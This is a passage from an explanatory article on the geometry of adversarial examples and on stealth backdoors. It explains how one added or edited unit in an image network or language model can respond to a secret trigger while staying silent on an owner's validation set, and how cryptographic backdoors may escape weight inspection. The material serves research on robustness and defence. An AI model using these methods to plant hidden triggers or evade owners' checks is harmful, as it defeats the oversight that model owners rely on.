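The bounds weaken quickly if the data are denser. In 3,072 dimensions, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 89% with A = 10, and the formula guarantees nothing with A = 100. In 10,000 dimensions, it guarantees more than 99.9% accuracy even with A = 100. Like the existence theorems, the bounds fail when A grows exponentially with n.

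Finding the attack is easy in this model. Sutton and colleagues replace the sudden switch between labels with a smooth one, so that the classifier has a gradient. They prove that, with probability 1, the gradient points along the shortest route to the boundary. An attacker can then move the input further in that direction until the label changes.

The same attack also works on other inputs. Suppose a perturbation pushes one point past the boundary by more than some distance g. With probability at least

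(1 − A(1 − g²/4)^(n/2))²,

every such perturbation also changes the label of a second random point from the same class. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.1 typically pushes a point 0.05 past the boundary. For g = 0.05 the formula guarantees only 38%, but the calculated value is about 97%. The points of a class are all at nearly the same distance from the boundary, so a step that takes one of them across usually takes the others too.

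Researchers had already found such perturbations in real networks. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced the term for a single fixed change that alters the labels a classifier gives to most images. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, universal perturbations no larger than 4% of the images' size fooled leading classifiers on about 80% or more of images. The two-ball model explains only part of this, because a step that takes one class across the boundary moves the other class further from it, whereas the perturbations in the experiments worked on images of many classes.

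The two-ball model also has a more basic limitation. Its classifier is the best possible one when the balls are evenly filled, and a perturbation of length 0.1 turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, so the new label is reasonable, as it was for points near the equator of a sphere divided into hemispheres. A small change to a photograph of a cat does not produce a typical photograph of an aeroplane. The model therefore can't explain why image classifiers have boundaries so close to their data, though it does explain why neither high accuracy nor resistance to noise need reveal such boundaries if they exist.

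### Why a margin hides the weakness

Sutton and colleagues build a second model to find out what hides the weakness. They cut a ball of radius 1 in half and separate the halves until their flat faces are 2e apart. Each half is a class, and the boundary runs midway between them. The classifier now makes no mistakes, and every point is at least e from the boundary.

With e = 0.05, at least 97.9% of points are open to an attack of length 0.1, because nearly all of a high-dimensional half-ball lies close to its flat face. Random noise of that length still has less than a 10⁻¹⁹² chance of changing a label, since the single-point bound applies to every point. (Sutton and colleagues print this bound with ¼ in place of ½, but their proof gives ½.)

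If there is no gap (e = 0), nearly every point is still open to attack, but testing with random noise can now reveal the problem. Sutton and colleagues prove that the share of random perturbations that change a label no longer falls to zero as the dimension grows. For d = 0.1, their theorem guarantees a share of at least 0.16%, and a direct calculation gives a limit of arctan(d)/π, or about 3.2%. A tester who tried one random perturbation on each of 1,000 inputs could expect about 32 changed labels with no gap, but none with a margin of 0.05.

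The noise typically moves a point about 0.0018 towards or away from the boundary, so only points within about that distance reveal the weakness. A margin of 0.05 keeps every point well beyond this range but within reach of an attack of length 0.1. Margins are still not harmful, because removing the gap would make the weakness easier to see only by making the classifier worse, and a margin wider than 0.1 would protect fully against attacks of that length.

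Sutton and colleagues express the difference with two definitions of stability. A classifier is *d-stable* at a point if no perturbation of length up to d changes its answer there. It is *d-stable with confidence v* if a random perturbation, drawn from a stated distribution, leaves the answer unchanged with probability at least v. A point 0.05 from a flat boundary is not 0.1-stable, but it is 0.1-stable with confidence above 1 − 10⁻¹⁹². They call this combination deterministic instability with probabilistic stability.

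For the same geometric reason, random noise rarely undoes a successful attack. Once an attacker has pushed an input 0.05 past a flat boundary, noise of length 0.1 is just as unlikely to push it back.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Sutton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in trained networks. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), a set of German traffic signs, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the first three, they trained many small networks, each to tell two classes apart. For ImageNet, they tested two pretrained networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 images.

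For every image that a network labelled correctly, they computed the gradient once and moved the image along it, trying 256 evenly spaced lengths up to 5. If the label changed, they recorded the shortest length that changed it. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of that length, and counted the image as sensitive to noise if any of them changed its label.

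| Test images | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| Open to attack | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Upset by noise, 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost none | almost none |
| Upset by noise, 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | almost none | almost none |
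| Upset by noise, 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The first three columns are medians over pairs of classes, nine pairs for CIFAR-10. The noise figures are shares of the images that were open to attack.

The figures greatly overstate how often noise works, because a picture counts even if only one of its 2,000 noisy copies changes label. One CIFAR-10 picture of a cat changed label under an attack of length 1.94, which altered no colour value by more than 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise ten times as long altered some values by more than 1, yet only 83 of the 2,000 noisy copies changed label. For a picture of an aeroplane, only 4 of the 2,000 copies changed label.

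The results varied widely with the classes. Noise ten times as long as the attack changed the classification of 4.7% of the vulnerable test images when the network had to tell deer from horses, and 58.8% when it had to tell dogs from trucks. When the noise was no longer than the attack, it changed the classification of at most 0.26% of these images for any pair of CIFAR-10 classes.

ImageNet pictures have 150,528 values, about 49 times as many as CIFAR-10 pictures, and noise changed the classification of far fewer of them. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the higher dimension may be the reason, which would fit their theorems. The ImageNet networks also differed in design and number of classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

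### Why noise did more harm than the theory allows

The experiments match the theory in direction, but noise changed the classification of far more images than predicted. For noise ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, the single-point bound on the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is about one in ten million. With 2,000 draws per image, noise should therefore change the classification of at most 0.02% of images, but the measured share was about 2,000 times as high. At five times the distance, the predicted share is below one in 10²⁴, while the measured share was 2.57%.

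One possible reason is that the attacks were longer than necessary. Sutton and colleagues point out that the length they recorded is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, because their attack follows a single straight line and a better one might find a shorter route. Noise ten times as long as the recorded attack is more likely than not to change how an image is classified if the attack was at least 1.6 times as long as necessary. The CIFAR-10 figures would make sense if the attack was 1.6 times as long as necessary for about 40% of the images, 3.3 times for about 3%, and 8 times for about 0.2%.

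Errors of that size are plausible for such a simple attack. The shortest length it could record was about 0.02, even for an image much closer to the boundary. The same explanation is harder to believe on ImageNet, where it requires the attack to have been more than 11 times too long for about 2% of the images.

Curved boundaries could also account for the difference. Noise ten times as long as the margin moves an image almost entirely sideways, so even a slight bend in the boundary matters. For example, in 3,072 dimensions, the boundary could curve around an image like the inside of a sphere, with a radius 130 times the image's distance from the boundary. Noise ten times as long as that distance would then have about a 40% chance of changing the image's classification at least once in 2,000 draws.

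Sutton and colleagues also have a version of their noise theorem for boundaries that aren't flat, with no assumption about how the data are distributed. It assumes a limit on the boundary's slope, which is how far the boundary rises or falls per unit of sideways movement. When the noise is ten times as long as the margin, the theorem gives a useful bound only if the slope is below about one in ten. The proof of the √n rule by Fawzi and colleagues has an even stricter condition. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, it requires a radius of curvature more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary, although they report that the rule was accurate for real networks.

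A lower effective dimension is a less convincing explanation for the gap. A flat boundary in about 1,200 dimensions would reproduce the 40.57%, but it would take about 440 dimensions to match the figure for noise at five times the attack's length, and about 90 for noise at twice its length. The noise in these experiments also filled all 3,072 coordinates, and for a flat boundary the chance of crossing depends on that number rather than on the dimension of the data. This holds even if real images lie close to a structured surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, as *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests they may.

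A different notion of dimension could still matter. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) links robustness to the dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a class. Since this set ends at the decision boundary, its dimension describes the boundary's shape, so this explanation belongs with the one from curvature.

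Some evidence suggests that the attacks were too long. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared noise and attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using a stronger attack that recalculates its direction at every step. For each image, they estimated the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, and the distance to the nearest error the attack could find. For most images, the relationship between the noise level and the distance was close to what it would be if the boundary between classes were flat.

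This doesn't rule out curvature. Ford and colleagues looked at noise that succeeds once in 100 draws, while Sutton and colleagues needed only one success in 2,000, and a small bend affects the rarer event much more. Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through images, in which the boundary looked straight, but a bend with a radius 130 times the margin would be hard to see there.

### What longer noise reveals

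Ford and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same geometry. They argue that adversarial examples are no surprise once we know how often a classifier fails in noise. Let s be the standard deviation of normally distributed noise in each coordinate. For a flat boundary, the distance from an image to the nearest error is exactly

s × z,

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the error rate, as in the result for concentric spheres. If 1% of noisy copies get a wrong label at s = 0.1, then z = 2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away. In 3,072 dimensions the noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

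A tester can therefore learn something from noise if it is long enough. With a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, noise ten times as long as the shortest attack changes the label in about one in 70 million draws, noise 20 times as long in about 0.3%, and noise 55 times as long in 16%. Sutton and colleagues conclude that certifying robustness with random noise needs exponentially many samples, but this holds only if the noise stays within a fixed multiple of the attack's length as the dimension grows. Noise that changes each pixel by a fixed typical amount grows in proportion to the square root of the dimension, so its chance of crossing a flat boundary at a given distance does not fall.

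For images that already contain noise, Ford and colleagues don't need to assume that the boundary is flat. The noisy copies of an image follow a normal distribution, so the isoperimetric inequality for that distribution applies to them exactly, even though nobody knows the distribution of real images. For any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within s × z of an error. With s = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, at least half are within 0.23 of an error. Raising that limit to 0.5 would require an error rate below one in three million. Ford and colleagues tested five models and found all of them close to the limit, so none could become much more robust on noisy images without making fewer errors on them.

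By this inequality, a high error rate in noise proves that there are errors close to the noisy images, but a low error rate does not rule them out, because a curved boundary can come closer than a flat one with the same error rate. Bastounis and colleagues therefore warn that purely random stress tests are not enough.

### Training with noise

If noise reveals little about a classifier, training on noisy images might do little to protect it. Sutton and colleagues tested this on the nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes by adding fresh noise to each training image every time it was used. In the strongest version, every colour value changed by a random amount of up to 1, the full range of the scale. Median accuracy on clean test images fell from 95.8% to 84.0%, and the median share of correctly labelled images open to attack rose from 90.0% to 97.1%.

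Those shares include every attack up to length 5, so they could hide an increase in the distance to the boundary. The lengths of the attacks show no clear benefit from noise either. Averaged over the nine pairs, the mean length of a successful attack on a test image was 0.91 without noise, 0.51 when the noise changed each value by at most 0.1, and 1.01 with the strongest noise. Sutton and colleagues caution that the increase at higher noise levels may come from the loss of accuracy. They attacked only images that the network still labelled correctly, and the images closest to the boundary are the most likely to be mislabelled after noisy training.

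Ford and colleagues had better results with noise training. Their noise-trained networks tolerated more noise than ordinary networks and had boundaries farther from the images, on average. They varied the strength of the noise from zero to a maximum, so their networks also saw nearly clean images during training, and they measured distance with a stronger attack. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but no experiment has tested them separately. Even in their results, noise training mainly improved tolerance of noise, and adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images than noise training did.

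## The argument that a model can be altered without its owner's tests noticing

The adversarial examples discussed so far exist in classifiers that nobody has tampered with, whereas a stealth attacker edits the model to create a new weakness. High dimension helps the attacker for much the same reason that it makes random noise a poor test. Someone who knows the right direction can easily reach a region of feature space that may contain none of the points anyone else tries.

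The attack succeeds if it changes the model's output, here the score for a single class, by at most ε on every input in the owner's secret validation set V and by at least Δ on the trigger. V contains M inputs.

An attacker with a copy of V could easily retrain the model on V and the trigger together, since a network with more parameters than examples can usually fit every example. In 2020, Tyukin and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the attacker has never seen V and may change only one unit of the network.

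### A unit that stays silent on the tests

We can split a classifier network into two parts. The first turns an input into a feature vector x of n numbers, and the second turns x into a score for each class. The attacker adds the output of one new unit to the score of the class he wants:

A(x) = D × max(0, w·x − b),

where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, b is a threshold and D is a multiplier. Units of this type, called ReLUs, are common in image networks. The points where w·x equals b form a plane (strictly, a flat surface with n − 1 dimensions). On one side of the plane the unit's output is exactly zero, and on the other it grows in proportion to the distance from the plane.

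The attack works if this plane separates the trigger's feature vector from the feature vectors of all M validation inputs. The unit then adds nothing to any score the owner checks, so ε is zero. The unit adds as much as the attacker likes on the trigger, because he chooses D.

A sigmoid unit, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, can do nearly the same job. Its output never quite reaches zero, so it changes the validation scores slightly. The attacker can make that change as small as he wants, but this may require very large weights.

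The attacker doesn't know where the validation vectors are, only that they lie inside some ball. We can choose units so that the ball has radius 1 and its centre is at zero. He sets the plane at right angles to the line from the centre to the trigger's feature vector x′, a little short of x′. For this to work, no validation vector may extend too far in the trigger's direction. The theorem requires that

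x·x′ < γ|x′|² for every validation vector x,

where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, every validation vector stops short of 90% of the way to the trigger, measured along that line. The attacker puts the plane at 95%, which leaves a gap on both sides.

### Counting the triggers that fail

Suppose the attacker picks x′ at random, with every point of the ball equally likely. Tyukin and colleagues prove that the attack then succeeds with probability at least

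1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ.

To see why, take a single validation vector y and find the triggers that fail because of it. These are the points x′ for which x′·y ≥ γ|x′|². Dividing by γ and completing the square turns this condition into

|x′ − y/(2γ)| ≤ |y|/(2γ).

The triggers that fail for a validation vector y therefore fill a ball of radius |y|/(2γ). Since |y| ≤ 1, this ball has at most (1/(2γ))ⁿ times the volume of the unit ball. The M validation vectors give M such balls, which together cover at most M(1/(2γ))ⁿ of the unit ball's volume even if none overlap, and any trigger outside them succeeds.

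The proof's only assumption about how the owner chose the validation set is that the choice did not depend on the trigger. The limit is the same whether the owner drew the inputs at random or carefully spread them out.

The table gives the result for γ = 0.9. Its last column gives the validation set size at which the formula stops guaranteeing anything.

| Dimensions n | Upper limit on the chance of failure, M = 2,500 | Validation inputs at which the guarantee ends |
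|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 (no information) | 357 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 127,000 |
| 30 | 0.0055% | 46 million |
| 100 | about 7 × 10⁻²³ | 3 × 10²⁵ |

With 2,500 validation inputs, the theorem gives no useful bound on an attack's chance of failure in 10 dimensions, but in 30 dimensions it puts that chance below 1 in 10,000. To have a 50% chance of catching the attack in 30 dimensions, an owner would need at least 23 million validation inputs, and possibly more, because the balls where the attack fails can overlap or extend outside the large ball. In 100 dimensions, no owner could run enough tests.

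A ReLU unit does slightly better than the formula suggests. It outputs zero all the way up to the plane, so we can replace γ by 0.95 in the proof, and the failure limit in 30 dimensions falls to about 1 in 92,000. But no choice of γ brings that limit below M/2ⁿ. The 2020 result therefore makes high dimension look essential, and it would seem not to apply to a network with a narrow enough feature space.

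### Success in any number of dimensions

In their later paper (journal version 2024), Tyukin and colleagues show that dimension is less of an obstacle than this. A trigger drawn at random from the whole ball may land near the centre, where the attacker's plane cuts off a large part of the ball, so they fix the trigger's distance from the centre and choose only its direction at random.

Let R be the radius of a ball that contains the features of every validation input, and let the trigger's features lie at distance hR from its centre, with h at most 1. (A trigger outside the ball would always succeed, because a plane can separate it from the entire ball.) If the attacker can find an input with exactly the features he wants, the attack succeeds with probability at least

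1 − M × K × (1 − (γh)²)^((n−1)/2) / (γh),

where K is close to 1/√(2πn). The formula comes from the share of directions that point too close to a given validation vector.

When h is 1, the trigger lies on the surface of the ball, and the plane cuts off a thinner sliver around it as γ approaches 1. If the sliver is thin enough, a finite validation set almost never has a point in it, whatever the dimension. With 10 dimensions, 2,500 validation inputs and γ = 0.9, the new bound guarantees that the attack succeeds at least 79.6% of the time. The 2020 theorem gave no information in this case. Raising γ to 0.99 reduces the chance of failure to below 1 in 100,000.

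The thinner sliver requires larger weights, because the unit must stay at zero up to the plane and then climb to Δ over a shorter distance. The weights grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes them ten times as large. No comparison of outputs on V would reveal this, but someone who looked at the weights might notice. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which measures the traces that backdoors leave in inputs, features and parameters, finds that attacks adapted to blend in among the features still leave visible traces elsewhere. Cryptographers have designed backdoors meant to survive even an inspection of the weights.

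The attacker needs to know R, or at least a large enough radius, but not M. A preprint of the paper assumed that he knows an upper limit on the size of the validation set. The journal version drops this condition because the attack's construction doesn't depend on it.

A second theorem covers *targeted* triggers. The attacker starts from an ordinary input, such as a particular photograph, and looks for a trigger at distance hR from it in feature space. The same guarantees hold, with R now measured from the features of the chosen input. This lets the attacker disguise the trigger as legitimate data, although the theorem measures distance only between features, which may not match how similar two images look.

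### Validation sets that are smaller than they look

In practice an attacker won't find an input with exactly the features he wants. Tyukin and colleagues measure his inaccuracy as the distance by which he misses, divided by hR. The success rate guaranteed by their first two theorems falls sharply as this inaccuracy grows. With 200 dimensions, 2,500 validation inputs, γ = 0.9 and h = 1/3, the guaranteed rate is 95.6% at an inaccuracy of 0.01, 10.5% at 0.05 and zero at 0.10.

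These theorems allow for the worst possible validation set, in which every input rules out a different set of triggers. The third theorem instead assumes that the validation inputs are random and that their features are spread out. The features must lie in a ball of radius R/2, and the probability that an input's features fall in any smaller ball must be at most C times what it would be if they were spread evenly over the large ball. This is a version of the smeared distribution assumption from the theorems on adversarial examples.

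| Guaranteed success rate, by inaccuracy | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two theorems, 200 dimensions | 0.956 | 0.105 | −17.0 | −161.9 | −703.2 |
| Third theorem, 200 dimensions | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.886 | 0.533 | 0.148 |
| Third theorem, trigger varies in 5 directions | 0.669 | 0.624 | 0.565 | 0.504 | 0.444 |

All the figures use M = 2,500, and those for the third theorem also use C = 100. A negative value means there is no guarantee. At an inaccuracy of 0.05, the guarantee rises from 0.105 to 0.990.

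The third theorem gives a stronger guarantee because the validation vectors now surround a common centre. The main risk to the attack is that the direction from the target to the trigger points towards that centre. In 200 dimensions, a random direction comes within 80 degrees of any given direction less than 1% of the time, and this risk does not depend on the size of the validation set. Once the attacker has avoided it, each validation input has only a tiny chance of reaching the unit's active side, and M multiplies only that chance.

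Tyukin and colleagues call this effect *concentrational collapse*. A validation set that seems large enough by the first formula can be far too small. The attacker may not need to move the trigger's features in many directions. In the last row of the table, he can vary only five directions and still has a guaranteed success rate above 60% at an inaccuracy of 0.05, while the first formula gives about −813.

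The guarantee depends on C, though, which may be very large or infinite for a real network. If the features vary in fewer than n directions, or if many of them are often exactly zero, no finite C satisfies the condition in n dimensions. ReLU networks produce many exact zeros. In the CIFAR-10 network that Tyukin and colleagues attacked, an average picture had about 9 non-zero features out of 128. The third theorem therefore can't apply to that network's full feature space, though it may apply to a smaller set of directions.

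### Attacks on two small networks

The researchers planted attacks of this kind in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.56% of the test pictures correctly. For each of 20 attacks, they took a test picture, darkened it to 70% of its brightness, and searched for a trigger starting from the darkened picture. In 13 of the 20 attacks, the new unit's output was exactly zero on the whole validation set, which consisted of 1,000 random pictures from the training set. The successful triggers looked very much like the original pictures but had markedly different features.

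The theorems' prediction for this experiment depends on how many dimensions are counted. With the experiment's settings of γ = 0.9 and h = 0.5, the first formula puts the chance of failure below 1 in 20,000 if all 128 features count as dimensions and the triggers are exact. With nine dimensions, which is closer to what the sparse features allow, the formula's upper limit on that chance is about 123, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The measured failure rate was 7 in 20. This shows that the number of coordinates is a poor guide to an attacker's chance of success, and that attacks can work fairly often even when the theorem guarantees nothing.

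The MNIST experiments used 20 separately trained networks, each with 200 features, and a validation set of about 2,475 digits. The researchers also tried replacing an existing unit in these networks, which leaves the network's size and layout unchanged.

| MNIST attacks that succeeded, out of 20 | Adding a unit | Replacing a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard features, h = 1/3 | 20 | 17 |
| Fewer dimensions, h = 1/3 | 10 | 8 |
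| Fewer dimensions, h = 2/3 | 20 | 17 |

For the middle row, the researchers kept only about 30% of the directions in which the features varied around the target image. The attack's success rate fell by half, but recovered when they moved the triggers twice as far away in feature space. The formulas predict both effects. The MNIST triggers were easier to spot than the CIFAR-10 triggers because they looked noticeably different from the digits they were meant to resemble.

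The unaltered MNIST networks gave 14 of the 20 triggers the same label as the digit each came from, so the attacks didn't depend on finding existing adversarial examples. The attacker could also make the altered model give the trigger any label.

Replacing a neuron is riskier than adding one, because the network loses whatever the old neuron did. But trained networks often have redundant neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, the layer had 128 neurons, and removing any one of 85 of them changed no responses on the validation set. Removing any one of the other 43 changed fewer than 3% of the responses, and usually fewer than 1%.

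Tyukin and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST with layers of five different widths, training 100 networks for each. Removing the most dispensable neuron had no effect on the validation set in over 90% of the networks with layers of 400 neurons, and in over 60% of those with layers of only 10. When removal had an effect, the damage was usually worse in the narrow layers, and so easier for an owner to notice. An owner who tolerates small discrepancies is more exposed. A tolerance of 0.3% would have let every replacement pass in the networks with layers of 100 or 400 neurons. Pruning spare neurons is one of several defences they propose.

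These experiments are small. Thirteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 41% to 85%, and 20 successes in 20 trials with any rate above about 83%. The networks were modest even for their time, and the MNIST ones were trained on only 7,500 images. A real owner could check far more than 1,000 pictures, and a larger check would probably have caught some of the 13 successful CIFAR-10 attacks. The results show that single-unit attacks can work on trained networks, but they are too few to show how the success rate depends on network size or the number of validation inputs.

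### Whether an input can have the features the attacker needs

All three theorems assume that, once the trigger's features are chosen, some input has those features, at least approximately. This assumption, called *input reachability*, requires that for every point on the sphere where the trigger may lie, there is an input whose features are within the permitted inaccuracy of that point.

In a ReLU network's full feature space, this condition fails badly because ReLU outputs are never negative. If the attacker starts from a picture with 119 zeros among its 128 features, a step in a random direction would make about half of those zeros negative, which no input can do. The closest vector without negative values typically misses by about 68% of the intended distance, while the largest inaccuracy that Tyukin and colleagues consider in their tables is 30%.

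The solution is to use fewer directions. Near almost any starting input, small changes can increase or decrease certain combinations of features. In the space of those combinations, the attacker can reach every point within a small enough distance of the starting point. The attack still uses a single unit, and the theorems apply with the number of usable directions in place of n.

This keeps the argument valid but weakens the guarantee, because both the number of dimensions and the distance may now be small. With 200 usable directions, 2,500 validation inputs, exact triggers and γ = 0.9, the first formula gives a guarantee only if h is above about 0.26. With 9 directions and 1,000 validation inputs, h would have to be above about 0.94. Nobody can work out from mathematics alone how far a given network's features will move, so the attacker, or anyone assessing the risk, has to test it.

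Tyukin and colleagues also assume that the attacker can find a suitable input when one exists. They do not settle how difficult this search is in general, but report that it caused no significant problems in their experiments. They treated pixel values as continuous, whereas digital images usually store whole numbers. Inputs close enough to a trigger also activate the unit, so rounding the pixels need not spoil an attack, but the researchers did not test this.

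### Theorems meant for repairing errors

The mathematics behind stealth attacks came from an attempt to repair AI systems. In *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban and Tyukin (2017) proposed a way to correct a system's mistakes without retraining it, since retraining is slow and may introduce new mistakes. They attach a simple detector that recognises the situation in which the system went wrong. When the detector responds, a different rule takes over. Otherwise, the system behaves exactly as before.

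Such a detector has to separate one error from everything the system handles correctly. Gorban and Tyukin proved that in high dimension a single plane can usually do this. If we scatter 2.7 million points at random through a ball in 100 dimensions, there is a better than 99% chance that every point can be separated from all the others by a plane. In three dimensions, almost none of the points could be separated this way. Gorban and Tyukin also estimated that two units working together would have less than a 5 in a billion chance of failing to separate one point from 7 × 10¹⁶ others.

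Practical tests of the idea had begun a year earlier. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) reports that single-neuron correctors fixed more than ten independent mistakes without damaging the system's existing skills. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), the system was a network for detecting pedestrians, and the corrector was meant to remove false alarms.

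Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, then proved the result about failing balls that the 2020 stealth-attack theorem uses. They say that a good corrector should, among other things, be simple and not damage the existing system's skills. A stealth attacker wants the same things. The attacker changes the output on a secret trigger rather than on a known error, but, like the repairer, wants every other output to stay the same.

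The theorem about failing balls requires the special point to be random, which gives an attacker an advantage over a repairer. The attacker can pick the trigger at random, and the guarantee then holds for any validation set. A repairer can't choose where the errors occur, so Gorban and colleagues have to assume that the data have a smeared distribution. Repairers also often want to fix several related errors at once, and *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) describes applications that separate a small cluster of errors from a large data set.

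### Editing language models

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to change a few weights in one block of a language model so that it gives a chosen response to one particular prompt. The method can be used to correct a false statement that the model tends to make or to plant a stealth attack. It requires no retraining and no access to the training data, and in many cases a laptop is enough.

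A language model's prompts come from a discrete set, so an attacker can't adjust a trigger by tiny amounts, as he can with an image, and has to use whatever features a prompt produces. The model's normalisation layers compensate for this by rescaling feature vectors to a nearly fixed length, which puts them close to the surface of a sphere. A plane near the trigger then cuts off only a small cap, as it does when h is 1.

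How selective the edit is depends on how the features of other prompts are spread. The researchers measure this with a version of *intrinsic dimension*. Draw two feature vectors x and y independently from a distribution 𝒟, and define

n(𝒟, t) = −1 − log₂ P((x − y)·y ≥ t).

When t is zero, the event in brackets means that x extends at least as far as y in the direction of y, so the plane through y perpendicular to that direction fails to separate the two points. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, this happens with probability 2^−(d+1), and the formula gives exactly d. Features for which this happens more often have a lower intrinsic dimension, however many coordinates they have.

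Sutton and colleagues prove that a random prompt activates the edit with probability at most

2^(−(1 + n(𝒟, t))/2),

where t is a number slightly below zero that depends on the detector's threshold. An intrinsic dimension of 19 limits this probability to about 1 in 1,000, and one of 39 limits it to about 1 in a million. The same formula applies from the attacker's side. If he draws the trigger at random, for example by adding typing errors to a prompt or placing an unrelated sentence in front of it, then any fixed test prompt is just as unlikely to set it off. In that case the relevant intrinsic dimension is that of the possible triggers, which the attacker controls and can measure.

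They tested three language models of different designs, the largest with about eight billion parameters. They took 1,000 corrections from each of two collections of factual prompts and planted them one at a time. In the middle and later layers of all three models, virtually no other prompt in the collection activated an edit. Edits were less selective in early layers, where the intrinsic dimension was lower. Intrinsic dimension was highest about halfway through the networks, where the edits also worked best, and it was typically far below the number of coordinates. Attacks that used misspelt prompts or unexpected opening sentences were similarly selective.

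These edits slightly changed the text that the models produced for other prompts, because the researchers overwrote an existing neuron to make room for the new detector. In later layers, losing the old neuron caused most of the change. An owner who compared outputs exactly might notice it, but one who looked only for wrong answers probably wouldn't.

By this measure, a model that is easier to repair is also easier to sabotage. If a developer lowered the intrinsic dimension of the model's features to make attacks less selective, precise corrections would become harder too.

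### Marking ownership

An owner can use the same kind of unit to show that a stolen model is theirs. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues call this *staining* in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025). They give one neuron random weights and search for an image that makes it respond strongly. Ordinary images hardly affect the neuron, because their features are nearly perpendicular to the random weights. If a suspect model responds to the secret image in the expected way, it is probably a copy.

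In *locking*, the owner deliberately damages the model and adds a detector that undoes the damage when a small secret patch appears in the corner of the picture. Without the patch, the model performs badly. A detector in an early layer may be unreliable because the layer has too few dimensions, while one in a late layer needs a patch so large that it covers useful parts of the picture.

The staining experiments provide some of the evidence that the first stealth-attack experiments lacked. They used four standard networks for classifying images and detecting objects, including ResNet50, with 40 or 50 random detectors in each of several layers. No ordinary image produced a stronger response than the secret one in any of these trials. A single highly selective neuron can therefore exist in full-sized vision networks, and the owner can plant it without any training data. Unlike in a stealth attack,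 the researchers optimised the secret image freely, without needing it to resemble a photograph, so the results don't show how often a disguised trigger would work.

Sutton and colleagues also give a bound that anyone can compute from a fixed detector's test results. If 2,000 independent inputs produce no false alarm, the bound certifies that false alarms occur on at most about 4.3% of inputs, whatever the distribution of the data. This is reassuring for an owner who has added a stain to a model, but for an owner who fears an attack, the same results would not rule out a hidden detector that never responds to ordinary images.

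A thief who finds a silent neuron could remove it. To prevent this, Sutton and colleagues describe a stain added to the weights of a working neuron, so that deleting the stain also deletes something the model needs. But because staining no longer requires training, the thief can also add his own stain and claim the model. The researchers call this a *forging attack* and note that their method makes it easy.

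## The argument that tampering can escape even an inspection of the weights

A single-unit stealth attack can pass any check that compares outputs, but its large weights may reveal it to someone who inspects them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a supplier can hide tampering even from an examiner who has every weight. The proof covers two simple kinds of network and assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

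### A bank that buys a loan classifier

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan, and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank tests it on applications it has kept back and finds that it is as accurate as the company promised.

But the company has kept a secret key. With it, the company can find a slight change to any application that makes the classifier approve the loan, such as different final digits in the amount requested. It could sell these changes to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's accuracy test will almost certainly not reveal the scheme, because hardly any ordinary application contains such a change.

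Unlike the single trigger of a stealth attack, the key works on every or nearly every application. The bank can also examine the classifier much more thoroughly than it could by just running a fixed validation set.

### What "undetectable" means

Training involves random choices, so the same procedure can produce many different classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the procedure that the bank ordered with a dishonest one that produces a classifier together with a key. Let h be a classifier from the honest procedure and h′ one from the dishonest procedure. An examiner is any program A that studies a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects tampering. The two procedures are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every efficient examiner A, the difference

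|Pr[A(h′) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the examiner's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other fixed power of n. In plain words, an examiner with a realistic amount of computing time can hardly do better than guess. An examiner with unlimited time might do much better.

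The definition has two main versions, which differ in what the examiner can see. Under *black-box undetectability*, the examiner can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but may choose each input in the light of earlier answers. Under *white-box undetectability*, the examiner has a complete description of the model, including every weight. (For adversarial examples, the same two terms usually describe the attacker's access.)

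Either version guarantees that the altered classifier is about as accurate as one trained honestly, because an examiner could otherwise detect the tampering just by measuring accuracy.

### Any model, if the examiner can only submit inputs

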